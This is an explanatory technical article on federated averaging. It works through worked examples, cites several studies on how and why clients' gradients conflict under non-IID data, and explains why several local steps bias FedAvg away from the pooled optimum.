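# Gradient conflict between clients in federated learning and the bias of the averaged model

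## What are federated averaging and the pooled optimum?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders, called clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client downloads the current model, trains it on its own data and sends the changed model to a central server. The server averages the models it receives and sends out the result for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), where they also proposed the standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). Daly, Eichner and colleagues reviewed a decade of deployments in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) and still counted FedAvg and its variants among the most popular algorithms. Google uses federated learning to train next-word and emoji suggestions for its phone keyboard,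 and Apple and Meta run their own systems.

When clients' data differ, their updates move the shared model in different directions. Averaging can then converge to a different model from the one that best fits all the data together.

### Why the data stay put

Medicine is the usual example. A hospital may see too few patients with some disease to train a good model alone, and it often cannot share its records. Medical data fall under a special legal regime, as AEPD and EDPS (2025), the data protection authorities of Spain and of the European Union's institutions, note. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, lists cost, along with privacy and regulation, as a reason why records stay scattered over many health systems. On phones, the data include everything a person types, even passwords. Sending only a model update follows the principle of data minimisation,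 which is to collect no more data than the task needs. It does not make the data anonymous, because AEPD and EDPS warn that an attacker who examines updates may be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training set.

When data stay on the devices, communication is the main constraint, at least on phones. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB per second or less, and phones that take part only a few times a day, while charging on unmetered wi-fi. Each phone holds little data and has a fast processor, so computation time is negligible by comparison. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, estimated that a typical phone application takes 500 to 10,000 communication rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each. It is therefore worth doing much more computation on each device if this achieves more progress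 per round.

This is less true elsewhere. Among hospitals or banks, either computation or communication may be the bottleneck. For large models on phones, Daly and colleagues report that memory and computation have become the main limit, and that as of 2024, production systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters.

### The pooled loss and its minimum

A model's parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts, and a loss $f(\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts a set of examples. The gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ is the list of the loss's slopes, one per parameter. It points the way the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the opposite way,

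$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma \nabla f(\theta),$$

where the step size $\gamma$ sets how far. The Hessian $\nabla^2 f(\theta)$, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Since a gradient over every example is expensive, practitioners mostly use a stochastic gradient, which they compute on a small random batch. It is right on average but noisy, and descent with it goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients: it is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A negative value marks a conflict.

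Now let client $c$ hold $n_c$ of the $n$ examples in total, and let $f_c$ be the average loss on that client's examples. With $N$ clients, the pooled loss is

$$f(\theta) = \sum_{c=1}^{N} p_c f_c(\theta), \qquad p_c = \frac{n_c}{n}.$$

This is the average loss over all $n$ examples, as if they were stored in one dataset. Theoretical papers often give every client the same weight, $p_c = 1/N$, as Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024) do in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*. The pooled optimum $\theta^*$ is the parameter vector that minimises $f$. It is unique if every $f_c$ is strongly convex, meaning that $f_c$ curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction.

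The pooled optimum generally differs from the average of the clients' own optima. Suppose two clients train a model with a single parameter. Client 1 holds 300 examples and has the loss $f_1(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which is lowest at 0. Client 2 holds 100 examples and has the loss $f_2(\theta) = \tfrac{3}{2}(\theta - 4)^2$, which is lowest at 4 and curves three times as sharply. The pooled gradient is $\tfrac{3}{4}\theta + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 3(\theta - 4) = 1.5\,\theta - 3$, so $\theta^* = 2$, whereas the data-weighted average of 0 and 4 is 1. At $\theta^*$, the clients' gradients are 2 and −6, which cancel only when weighted by each client's share of the data.

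### One round of FedAvg

Avent and colleagues break a round into the five steps below, where $\theta_t$ is the shared model at the start of round $t$ and $H$ is the number of local steps.

1. The server picks a set $S_t$ of eligible clients. For phones, that means idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Those clients download $\theta_t$.
3. Each client starts from $\theta_c^0 = \theta_t$ and takes $H$ local steps, $\theta_c^{h+1} = \theta_c^h - \gamma\, g_c(\theta_c^h)$, where $g_c$ is a gradient on its own data, usually a stochastic one.
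4. Each client returns its final model $\theta_c^H$ or, equivalently, its client update $\Delta_c = \theta_c^H - \theta_t$. The server may stop waiting for stragglers once enough clients have reported.
5. The server forms the new model, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{c \in S_t} p_c \Delta_c$, with the weights rescaled to add up to one over the clients that took part.

The number of local steps depends on the batch size and how many passes a client makes through its data. A client with 600 examples that makes five passes in batches of ten takes 300 steps before it next communicates with the server.

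### One local step against several

Suppose that every client takes part, computes its gradient on all of its data, and takes a single step. The server weights the results by $p_c = n_c/n$. Then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_c p_c\big(\theta_t - \gamma \nabla f_c(\theta_t)\big) = \theta_t - \gamma \sum_c p_c \nabla f_c(\theta_t) = \theta_t - \gamma \nabla f(\theta_t).$$

The middle step uses only the common starting point and the fact that the weights add up to one. The result is gradient descent on the pooled loss, and McMahan and colleagues build FedAvg from this identity. The identity holds however the data are split. Even if one client held all the cat examples and another all the dog examples, and their gradients pointed in opposite directions, the server would take the same step as a single computer with all the data.

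The two-client example bears this out. Start at $\theta^* = 2$ with $\gamma = 0.1$. Client 1 moves to 1.8 and client 2 to 2.6, and the weighted average of those is 2 again. **So disagreement between clients does not, by itself, bias the average.**

Every condition matters, though. With stochastic gradients, the step becomes SGD on the pooled loss, which is correct on average but noisy. With the wrong weights, the algorithm descends a different loss, and in the example equal weights would make it converge to 3. With a second local step, each client computes its next gradient at its own updated model instead of the shared one, so the identity fails. Two local steps from $\theta^*$ move the average to 1.97, a small example of the bias that several local steps can cause.

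Taking several local steps per round reduces the number of rounds needed. McMahan and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, shuffled and split evenly among 100 clients. To reach 80% accuracy, training with one step per round needed 3,750 rounds, while FedAvg with 50 local steps needed 280. On next-word prediction, with over 500,000 clients that each held one person's social media posts, the figures were 820 rounds and 35.

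A client can instead use the extra computation to compute $H$ stochastic gradients per round, all at the shared model $\theta_t$, and the server can then take one step based on all of them. Patel, Glasgow and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning*, note that differences between clients' data do not affect this method, for the reason just given. But it updates the model only once per round, while FedAvg takes $H$ steps. Without noise, a client's $H$ gradients are identical, so all but the first add no information.

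### The pooled optimum is not a centrally trained network

For strongly convex losses, $\theta^*$ is unique, and one can measure how far from it an algorithm ends up. Neural network losses, however, have many minima, nobody can compute the lowest one, and two good networks may have quite different parameters. Experimenters therefore use centralised training as the reference. They train the same network on the combined data in the ordinary way and compare its test accuracy with that of the federated model.

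That is a useful benchmark, but it differs from $\theta^*$. It depends on the network and the training recipe. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, central SGD reached 86% after 197,500 steps and FedAvg reached 85% after 2,000 rounds, at a time when the best classifiers scored 96.5%. The lowest training loss also does not guarantee the best test accuracy. On the MNIST handwritten digits, McMahan and colleagues' one-step training levelled off at 99.22%, while FedAvg reached 99.44%. They conjectured that averaging models also reduces overfitting. A federated model can thus match or beat a conventional one on test accuracy without being at the pooled optimum, and a gap in accuracy need not be a measure of bias.

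### How clients' data differ

Machine-learning theory often assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (IID), which here means that each client's examples resemble a random draw from all clients' combined data. Clients' data are almost never IID. The inputs $x$ and labels $y$ at client $c$ follow a distribution $P_c(x, y)$, and Avent and colleagues classify the differences between clients by which part of this distribution varies.

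The label proportions $P_c(y)$ may vary between clients. For example, kangaroos appear in photographs from Australia and from zoos, but hardly anywhere else. Or the input distribution $P_c(x)$ may vary while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, as when people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths.

The relation between input and label can differ too, and in either direction. One label may go with different inputs, since a parked car in winter is under snow in some places only. One input may also deserve different labels, since people disagree about whether a sentence sounds positive and finish the same phrase in different ways. This last case is the awkward one. If two clients want different answers to the same input, no single model can satisfy both, and the pooled optimum is a compromise. (Terminology here is a mess. Avent and colleagues keep "concept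 shift" for differing labels, while *A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) uses it for differing inputs as well.)

Finally, clients hold different amounts of data. McMahan and colleagues built a dataset from Shakespeare's plays with one client for each speaking role that had at least two lines. Many of the 1,146 clients had only a few lines, while a small number had a great many.

### How experiments imitate the differences

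Few researchers have a fleet of phones, so most divide a public dataset among simulated clients. Some divisions are natural, such as by author or by role. To make inputs with the same label differ between clients, experimenters may rotate the images by a different angle for each group of clients. *Benchmarking FedAvg and FedCurv for Image Classification Tasks* (2023), which compares FedAvg with one of its variants, simulates three kinds of label skew, as well as unequal amounts of data and shifted inputs. But as Avent and colleagues observe, most experiments vary only the label proportions, while real data probably mix all these effects.

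The crudest way to give clients different data is to sort the data by label before dividing it. McMahan and colleagues did this with MNIST, in a split they themselves called pathological. They ordered the images by digit, cut them into 200 shards of 300, and gave each of 100 clients two shards, so most clients had images of only two digits.

The Dirichlet split gives finer control. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over sets of proportions, and its parameter $\alpha$ determines how uneven those proportions tend to be. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) drew class proportions $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$ separately for each of 100 clients, where $p$ is the class mix of the whole dataset. They then gave each client 500 CIFAR-10 images in those proportions. Clients approach the same mix as $\alpha$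 grows, and each ends up with a single class as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero.

Values of $\alpha$ from different papers are not always comparable. In Hsu and colleagues' formula, every entry of $p$ is 0.1 when there are ten equally common classes. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which splits mathematics questions for language models using question type as the label, leaves out $p$ and uses $\alpha$ for every entry. For ten classes, its $\alpha = 0.5$ corresponds to $\alpha = 5$ in Hsu and colleagues' formula. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) instead divides each class among the clients, so the amount of data per client also varies. There, $\alpha = 0.05$ leaves a client with two or three classes, and $\alpha = 5$ gives a fairly balanced mix.

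Experiments also have to specify which clients train in each round. Under full participation, every client trains in every round, which is realistic for a typical project between hospitals or banks, with 2 to 100 organisations. Under partial participation, the server samples some of the clients each round. This is necessary with millions of phones, most of which will train a given model at most once. Hsu and colleagues sampled 5, 10, 20 or 40 of their 100 clients per round.

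When the server samples clients, the one-step identity no longer holds exactly. If clients hold equal amounts of data and the server draws them uniformly at random, the combined gradient equals the pooled gradient only on average, and it varies more as the clients become less alike. McMahan and colleagues' runs with one step per round on each client's full data show this. With one client per round, a small network needed 1,455 rounds to reach 97% accuracy on MNIST digits when the data was shuffled and 4,278 when it was sorted. With ten clients per round, it needed 1,474 and 1,796. With twenty, it needed 1,658 and 1,528, so the sorted split was no slower.

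## Why do clients' gradients conflict, and how is conflict measured?

Two clients' gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. A small gradient descent step on one client's loss then raises the other's. The simplest case needs only two classes and one example of each.

### Opposite labels give opposite gradients

The last layer of a classifier computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $\hat y_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class $k$, which works out as $-z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating this gives

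$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial z} = \hat y - y,$$

where $y$ is the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else.

Suppose the model is undecided between classes A and B, so $\hat y = (0.5, 0.5)$. A client that holds only class A has the gradient $(0.5, 0.5) - (1, 0) = (-0.5, 0.5)$, and one that holds only class B has $(0.5, -0.5)$. These gradients are opposite, so their cosine is −1. The conflict is weaker with more classes. If the model is undecided among ten classes, the gradients of two such clients have a cosine of $-1/9$, because both clients' updates lower the logits of the eight classes that neither holds.

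Most clients hold a mixture of classes. If the model predicts the same $\hat y$ for every example, a client with label proportions $q_c$ has the average gradient $\hat y - q_c$. With two classes and a prediction of 50% for each, a client with 51% of its examples in class A and another with 49% still have gradients with a cosine of −1. Cosine ignores the size of the disagreement, and each gradient here is only a fiftieth as long as it would be if the client held a single class.

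The conflict carries over from the logits to the weights. The last layer computes $z = Wh$, where $h$ is the vector of features from the layer below. Baek, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning with Feedback Alignment*, write each layer's weight gradient as an error signal times the layer's input. For the last layer, that is $(\hat y - y)h^\top$. With $\delta = \hat y - y$, the inner product of two such gradients splits into two factors:

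$$\langle \delta_1 h_1^\top,\ \delta_2 h_2^\top \rangle = (\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2)(h_1 \cdot h_2).$$

The cosines multiply in the same way. If the errors point in exactly opposite directions and the features have a cosine of 0.8, the weight gradients have a cosine of −0.8. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so their features cannot have a negative inner product. In these networks, clients whose gradients conflict at the logits also have conflicting weight gradients, unless their features do not overlap at all.

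To reach earlier layers, backpropagation multiplies the error by $W^\top$, which again gives opposite vectors for the two clients. It then zeroes the entries of units that are inactive for the given input. Because different inputs activate different units, the two clients' vectors are less exactly opposite in these layers.

Training can resolve this kind of conflict. Once the network produces distinct features for A and B, the factor $h_1 \cdot h_2$ shrinks, and once it predicts both correctly, the errors shrink too. But if two clients label the same input differently, the features are identical and the errors cannot both reach zero.

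### Why clients must disagree at the pooled optimum

At the pooled optimum the pooled gradient is zero. Writing $g_c$ for $\nabla f_c(\theta^*)$, this means $\sum_c p_c g_c = 0$. Take the inner product of both sides with one client's gradient:

$$p_c \|g_c\|^2 + \sum_{d \neq c} p_d \langle g_c, g_d \rangle = 0.$$

If $g_c$ is not zero, the first term is positive, so at least one of the inner products must be negative. Every client with a nonzero gradient therefore conflicts with at least one other client. Conflict is absent only when all the gradients are zero, as they would be in a network that fits every client's examples perfectly.

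The same algebra shows how strong the conflict can be. Scale each gradient to length one, call the results $u_c$, and let $\bar c$ be the mean cosine over all pairs of clients. Then

$$\Big\|\sum_c u_c\Big\|^2 = N + N(N-1)\,\bar c.$$

With equal weights and equally long gradients, the left side is zero at the optimum and $\bar c = -1/(N-1)$. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the lowest mean cosine any $N$ vectors can have, because the left side can never be negative. The minimum is −1 for two clients, −0.25 for five and about −0.05 for twenty. A mean of −0.05 among twenty clients is therefore about as much conflict as twenty vectors can have on average, even though it is close to zero.

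Clients' gradients may not conflict at all away from the optimum. In the earlier example, the two clients have gradients $\theta$ and $3(\theta - 4)$. Both gradients are positive above 4 and negative below 0, so they conflict only between the two clients' optima. If training starts at 10, there is no conflict until $\theta$ falls below 4. Neural networks probably behave similarly, with early gradients sharing a large common part that shrinks during training and leaves the parts that cancel. Conflict should then grow even though each client's data stay the same.

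Gradient conflict should also appear with IID data. Two random halves of a dataset have slightly different losses and therefore slightly different optima, and their gradients conflict in a small region between those optima.

*Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) shows how client updates can cancel in the average. In one run, one client held the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. In another, both held random digits, but with labels swapped between the clients. Over 1,000 rounds the average update went to zero in both runs, so both would appear to have converged if the server tracked only the average. The larger of the two client updates also shrank with the divided digits, but with the swapped labels it stagnated and even grew, so the average was small only because large updates cancelled.

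### Early measurements on CIFAR-10

Zhang, Sun and Chen (2023), in *Tackling the Non-IID Issue in Heterogeneous Federated Learning by Gradient Harmonization*, measured these conflicts and then proposed a way to remove them at the server. They trained a small convolutional network on a Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and computed the cosine between every pair of client updates in the last round. With five clients, the lowest cosine was −0.06 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and −0.12 at $\alpha = 0.01$. With ten clients, it fell to −0.22. Conflicts became more frequent as training went on, and less severe conflicts also occurred with IID data.

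The zero-sum argument predicts both the growth of conflict over training and the conflict under IID data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the growth to the distance between the clients' minima and the global minimum, which is compatible with that argument. The drop to −0.22 when clients were added does not show that a typical pair disagreed more. Five clients form 10 pairs and ten clients form 45, and the lowest of 45 values tends to be lower than the lowest of 10 even if nothing else changes.

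Noise is another source of conflict, even under IID data. Suppose all clients share a true gradient $g$ and each adds independent noise with mean squared length $s^2$. The cosine between two clients' gradients is then roughly $\|g\|^2 / (\|g\|^2 + s^2)$, which is 0.5 when $s = \|g\|$ and 0.1 when $s = 3\|g\|$. As $g$ shrinks, the cosine approaches zero and its sign becomes random.

This may explain the results in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023). With one step per round, the cosines varied widely and many pairs had negative cosines, whether or not the data were IID. FedAvg's client updates, which add up many steps, pointed in almost identical directions on IID data and were less similar on non-IID data. Seo, Catak and Rong (2025), in *Understanding Federated Learning from IID to Non-IID dataset*, also conclude that IID clients' updates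 align, but they infer this from accuracy curves that barely changed when they varied how much data each client had, and they did not measure angles.

Taking several local steps does not always bring clients' updates closer together, though. The 2021 paper *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs among 50 clients and found that FedAvg's updates were nearly orthogonal on every task, while one-step gradients were noticeably more aligned, especially in the middle of training. A likely reason is that more local steps average out noise but also give each client more time to fit its own data.

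### What a cosine between clients leaves out

Averaging the pairwise cosines can hide a conflict. Gwardys and colleagues give the example of three gradients, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, whose mean cosine is about 0.15 even though the last two conflict.

Conflict between two gradients also does not always cause harm. In another of Gwardys and colleagues' examples, the gradients $(3, 0)$ and $(-1, 2)$ have an inner product of −3, but their average, $(1, 1)$, has a positive inner product with both, so a small gradient-descent step using the average lowers both losses.

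*CRAFT* (2026) defines conflict between a client's gradient and the aggregate gradient $\bar g$. When the server steps from $\theta$ to $\theta - \gamma \bar g$, client $c$'s loss changes by approximately $-\gamma \langle \nabla f_c(\theta), \bar g \rangle$, so a negative inner product means that the step raises that client's loss. But at the pooled optimum the aggregate gradient is zero, so every client's inner product with it is zero, no matter how much the clients' gradients differ.

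The same training run can show conflict under one definition but not the other. Gwardys and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 under several splits and measured conflict both ways. The cosines below come from runs with UPGrad, a server rule that alters the average so that it opposes no client's update. The last two columns give the share of rounds in which the ordinary weighted average would have opposed at least one client's update, first in the UPGrad runs and then in ordinary FedAvg runs.

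| Data split | Clients | Mean cosine | Lowest possible mean | Pairs in conflict | Average opposes a client (UPGrad runs) | Average opposes a client (FedAvg runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, α = 10 | 20 | +0.081 | −0.053 | 50% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 20 | +0.029 | −0.053 | 55% | 36% | 0.2% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 20 | +0.005 | −0.053 | 57% | 84% | 7.7% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 20 | −0.014 | −0.053 | 60% | 98% | 65% |
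| Two classes each, none shared | 5 | −0.151 | −0.25 | 99% | 6% | 0.1% |

Half of all pairs conflict even when the split is almost uniform, and a far more uneven split raises that share by only ten percentage points. The mean is also a poor guide to the extremes. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it is slightly positive, but the most opposed pair reached −0.65.

Symmetry explains how nearly every pair of clients in the last row can conflict while the average almost never opposes any client. If $N$ gradients have the same length, the same weight and the same cosine $c$ with one another, each one's inner product with the average is proportional to $1 + (N-1)c$, and the floor on the mean cosine keeps this from going below zero. Each client's own contribution to the average offsets the others' opposition. The average opposes a client when that client has less weight than its opponents. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the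 largest client typically held about 40 times as much data as the smallest. When Gwardys and colleagues gave all clients equal weight at $\alpha = 0.5$, the average opposed some client in only 1.7% of rounds.

All these figures are for client updates rather than gradients. At $\alpha = 0.5$, where clients took an average of 62 local steps per round, the median cosine between a client's update and its true gradient at the start of the round fell from 0.85 in the first round to 0.28 in the sixtieth. By then, the average update opposed 4.5 of the 20 clients' updates but 9.8 of their gradients. Conflict between updates is therefore a poor guide to which clients a step will hurt, but the server normally has access only to the updates.

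### Measures of dissimilarity

Convergence proofs need a bound on how far clients differ, and cosines do not give one because they ignore length. The standard bound comes from Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2020), in *SCAFFOLD*. Clients have $(G, B)$-bounded gradient dissimilarity if, for every $\theta$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} \|\nabla f_c(\theta)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2, \qquad G \ge 0,\ B \ge 1.$$

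Identical clients satisfy the bound with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$. The pooled gradient is zero at the pooled optimum, so $G^2$ alone has to bound the disagreement that remains there. Away from the optimum, the $B$ term allows the clients' gradients to grow with the pooled gradient.

In the two-client example, with $p_c$ in place of $1/N$, the left side at $\theta^* = 2$ is $\tfrac34 \cdot 2^2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 6^2 = 12$. The bound holds for every $\theta$ with $G^2 = 18$ and $B^2 = 2$, but no value of $G$ is large enough when $B = 1$. Setting $B = 1$ amounts to putting a uniform limit on the spread of the clients' gradients around their average. Here the spread is $\tfrac34(6 - \theta)^2$, which grows without limit because the two clients' parabolas have different curvatures.

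So the uniform bound is very restrictive. A much weaker condition limits the dissimilarity only at the optimum,

$$\zeta_*^2 = \sum_c p_c \|\nabla f_c(\theta^*)\|^2,$$

which is 12 in the example. It is zero exactly when $\theta^*$ is a stationary point for every client. But it carries no information about any other point. Clients with losses $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $\tfrac32\theta^2$ share an optimum, so $\zeta_* = 0$, yet everywhere else one gradient is three times as long as the other. Patel and colleagues proved that a limit on $\zeta_*$ is not enough to show that FedAvg beats taking one well-averaged step per round on general convex losses. Among the conditions on gradients that they examined, only the uniform bound over the whole space gave enough control.

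*What's in a Smoothness Constant?* (2026) therefore places a third kind of condition beside these two, a limit on how much clients' curvature differs. Karimireddy and colleagues write it as

$$\|\nabla^2 f_c(\theta) - \nabla^2 f(\theta)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every client and every } \theta.$$

In the two-client example, the curvatures are 1 and 3 and the pooled curvature is 1.5, so $\delta = 1.5$. This measure does not depend on where the clients' optima lie. The losses $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta - 100)^2$ have $\delta = 0$, although their gradients differ by 100 everywhere. Karimireddy and colleagues observe that gradient and curvature dissimilarity are independent, so either can be zero while the other is large.

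None of these constants measures direction. They are also worst cases over every possible $\theta$, including values that training never reaches. For a neural network, experimenters can't compute them exactly and can only estimate them along a training run.

### Which layers disagree most

Many papers find that clients disagree most in the last layers. *GC-Fed* (2025) gives the usual reason, as in the softmax example: the classifier layer maps features to particular classes, and clients lack some classes or hold them in different proportions. *No Fear of Heterogeneity* (2021) ran the same test images through different clients' models and compared the features layer by layer. On non-IID data, the features differed most in the deeper layers. *PLayer-FL* (2025) found the same after a single epoch. In its experiments on four datasets, gradient variance and total curvature, both per parameter,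 also rose sharply in the final layers.

Measuring conflict by cosine gives a different result. During training, Baek and colleagues repeatedly identified the layer whose client updates had the lowest average cosine with the mean update. In MobileNetV2, a compact image network, over 70% of these layers were in the initial block or the first three of seven stages. The layers where client updates agreed most were often in later stages, but the initial block was the best aligned in 16% of selections, so the pattern is inconsistent even by this measure.

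In *Towards Layer-wise Personalized Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2024) counted the pairs of conflicting gradients in each layer on CIFAR-10 and found that the number did not rise steadily from input to output. They also, inconsistently, describe conflict as low in the first layers and high in the deep ones. Their firmer finding is that most of the conflict occurs in a few layers.

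These results can all be right because they use different measures. A layer with small, noisy gradients has low cosine similarity between clients but contributes little to the total difference between them. Clients' gradients for the last layer may differ greatly in absolute terms and still point in similar directions. Feature similarity depends on what each client's model computes after training, not on any one gradient. A claim that conflict is concentrated in the classifier should therefore include the measure used.

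In fine-tuned language models, a similar difference appears within a single layer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix and trains a small correction to it, the product $BA$, where $A$ acts on the layer's input and $B$ produces the output. *CF-LoRA* (2026) trained 12 clients on a sentiment dataset for four local epochs from the same starting point. The clients' $B$ matrices grew apart quickly as the data split between clients became more uneven, while their $A$ matrices stayed closer together and were little affected by the split. LoRA normally starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values, so the clients' $A$ matrices keep a large common part that doesn't reflect agreement about the data, which may partly explain the difference.

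A different kind of evidence suggests that the disagreement is systematic. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) traced circuits, the parts of a network that produce the prediction for a given class. From one round to the next, a client's circuits overlapped by about 85 to 92%, even on highly skewed data. Between clients, the overlap was about 80% on IID data and fell as the data became more skewed. Each client settles on a stable solution that differs from the other clients' solutions, a pattern that noise would not produce.

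### Disagreement by frequency

In *SpecGradFilter*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2026) claim that the disagreement also concentrates in low frequencies. They flatten each layer's gradient into a list of numbers and treat the list as a signal. A Fourier transform separates slow variations along the list from fast ones, and they divide the frequencies into ten equal bands. In each band they compute the weighted variance of the clients' gradients around their average. The ten variances add up to the layer's total disagreement, so each band accounts for a definite share of it.

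They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the clients active in each round, and collected gradients at rounds 0, 30, 60 and 90. If disagreement were spread evenly across the ten bands, each would contain 10% of it. The lowest band contained 50.8% on nearly IID data ($\alpha = 100$) and 71.6% at $\alpha = 0.1$. Total disagreement rose by a factor of 2.55 from $\alpha = 100$ to $\alpha = 0.1$, and the lowest band accounted for about 80% of the increase. Disagreement in the five highest bands combined rose by a factor of only 1.44.

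The arithmetic is correct, but "frequency" here refers to the order in which the software stores the parameters, not to coarse or fine detail in the images. Reordering a network's hidden units, together with the weights attached to them, would change the spectrum without changing any prediction. Yuan and colleagues also describe the low frequencies as dominant in the gradient's energy, so clients may differ most there simply because the gradients are largest there.

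This may be because a weight gradient is an error times an input, and inputs to a layer are often non-negative. The weights leading into one unit then tend to get gradients of the same sign, which form long runs in the list and appear as low frequencies. If a unit's error has opposite signs on two clients, their gradients have opposite signs along the whole run. If this explanation is right, the spectral result reflects the same conflict as the softmax example. The increase from 51% to 72% does show that uneven data add mainly low-frequency disagreement, at least for one network and one dataset.

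## Why does averaging miss the pooled optimum?

If the shared model is at the pooled optimum $\theta^*$ and each client takes one local step, the clients' gradients cancel in the average and the model stays there. With more steps, the later gradients may not cancel, so FedAvg settles at a different point. The distance from that point to $\theta^*$ is the fixed-point bias.

This bias arises only if clients take several local steps and have different optima. If their losses are quadratic, the bias also requires their curvatures to differ.

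### A two-client example

Take a model with one parameter that predicts $\theta x$ for an input $x$, and two clients with one example each and equal weight. Client 1 has the input 1 with the label 0. Client 2 has the input 2 with the label 2. With half the squared error as the loss,

$$f_1(\theta) = \tfrac12\theta^2, \qquad f_2(\theta) = \tfrac12(2\theta - 2)^2 = \tfrac42(\theta - 1)^2.$$

Client 1's optimum is 0 and its curvature is 1. Client 2's optimum is 1, and its curvature is 4 because its input is twice as large. The pooled gradient is $\tfrac12[\theta + 4(\theta - 1)] = 2.5\,\theta - 2$, which is zero at $\theta^* = 0.8$. The clients' gradients at $\theta^*$ are 0.8 and −0.8.

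Let $\gamma = 0.1$, and let both clients take part in every round with exact gradients. From 0.8, the first local step takes client 1 to 0.72 and client 2 to 0.88, which still average 0.8. But at these new points the gradients are 0.72 and −0.48. After a second step the clients are at 0.648 and 0.928, and the average has fallen to 0.788. The next round starts from 0.788, and the average continues to fall over later rounds until it converges to about 0.771, where the two client updates are again equal and opposite.

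The settling point has a simple formula for any $H$. On a quadratic loss with curvature $a_c$, each gradient step multiplies the distance to the client's own optimum $\theta_c^*$ by $1 - \gamma a_c$. After $H$ steps from $\theta$, the client is at

$$\theta_c^H = \theta_c^* + (1 - \gamma a_c)^H(\theta - \theta_c^*).$$

It has therefore covered a fraction $w_c = 1 - (1 - \gamma a_c)^H$ of the way to its optimum, and its update is $w_c(\theta_c^* - \theta)$. The shared model stops moving when the weighted average of these updates is zero, which happens at

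$$\theta_\infty = \frac{\sum_c p_c w_c \theta_c^*}{\sum_c p_c w_c}.$$

This is an average of the clients' optima, with weights that depend on how far each client gets in one round. For the two clients here, it gives the following.

| Local steps $H$ | Client 1's fraction, $1 - 0.9^H$ | Client 2's fraction, $1 - 0.6^H$ | FedAvg settles at | Pooled loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
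| 2 | 0.190 | 0.640 | 0.771 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.922 | 0.693 | 0.214 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.994 | 0.604 | 0.248 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.313 |

With one local step, the fractions of the distance that the clients cover towards their own optima are proportional to their curvatures, 1 to 4. The pooled optimum weights the clients' optima in the same proportion, so there is no bias. With more steps, client 2 gets close to its optimum first because its curvature is higher, and further steps then move it very little. It has covered 92% of the distance after five steps and 99% after ten, while client 1 has covered 41% and 65%. Client 2's share of the total weight therefore falls from 80% towards 50% as the number of steps grows.

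Client 2 counts for more in the pooled loss because its error grows faster as $\theta$ moves away from its optimum. The server receives only how far each client moved. Once both clients reach their optima, their updates no longer depend on how steep their losses were.

Because the pooled loss is flat at its minimum, a small bias raises it only slightly. The increase grows with the square of the bias and is about 0.001 after two local steps.

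### The same conflict without the bias

If client 2's example instead has input 1 and label 1, then $f_2(\theta) = \tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$, both curvatures are 1, and $\theta^* = 0.5$. The two clients' gradients at $\theta^*$ are 0.5 and −0.5, so their cosine is −1, as in the first example.

After $h$ local steps from $\theta^*$, the two clients' gradients are $0.5 \cdot 0.9^h$ and $-0.5 \cdot 0.9^h$, so they always cancel. Ten local steps take client 1 to 0.174 and client 2 to 0.826, and the average is still 0.5. The bias is zero for every $H$, even though the gradients are directly opposed. Moving client 2's optimum to 100 would make the gradients a hundred times as large and still cause no bias.

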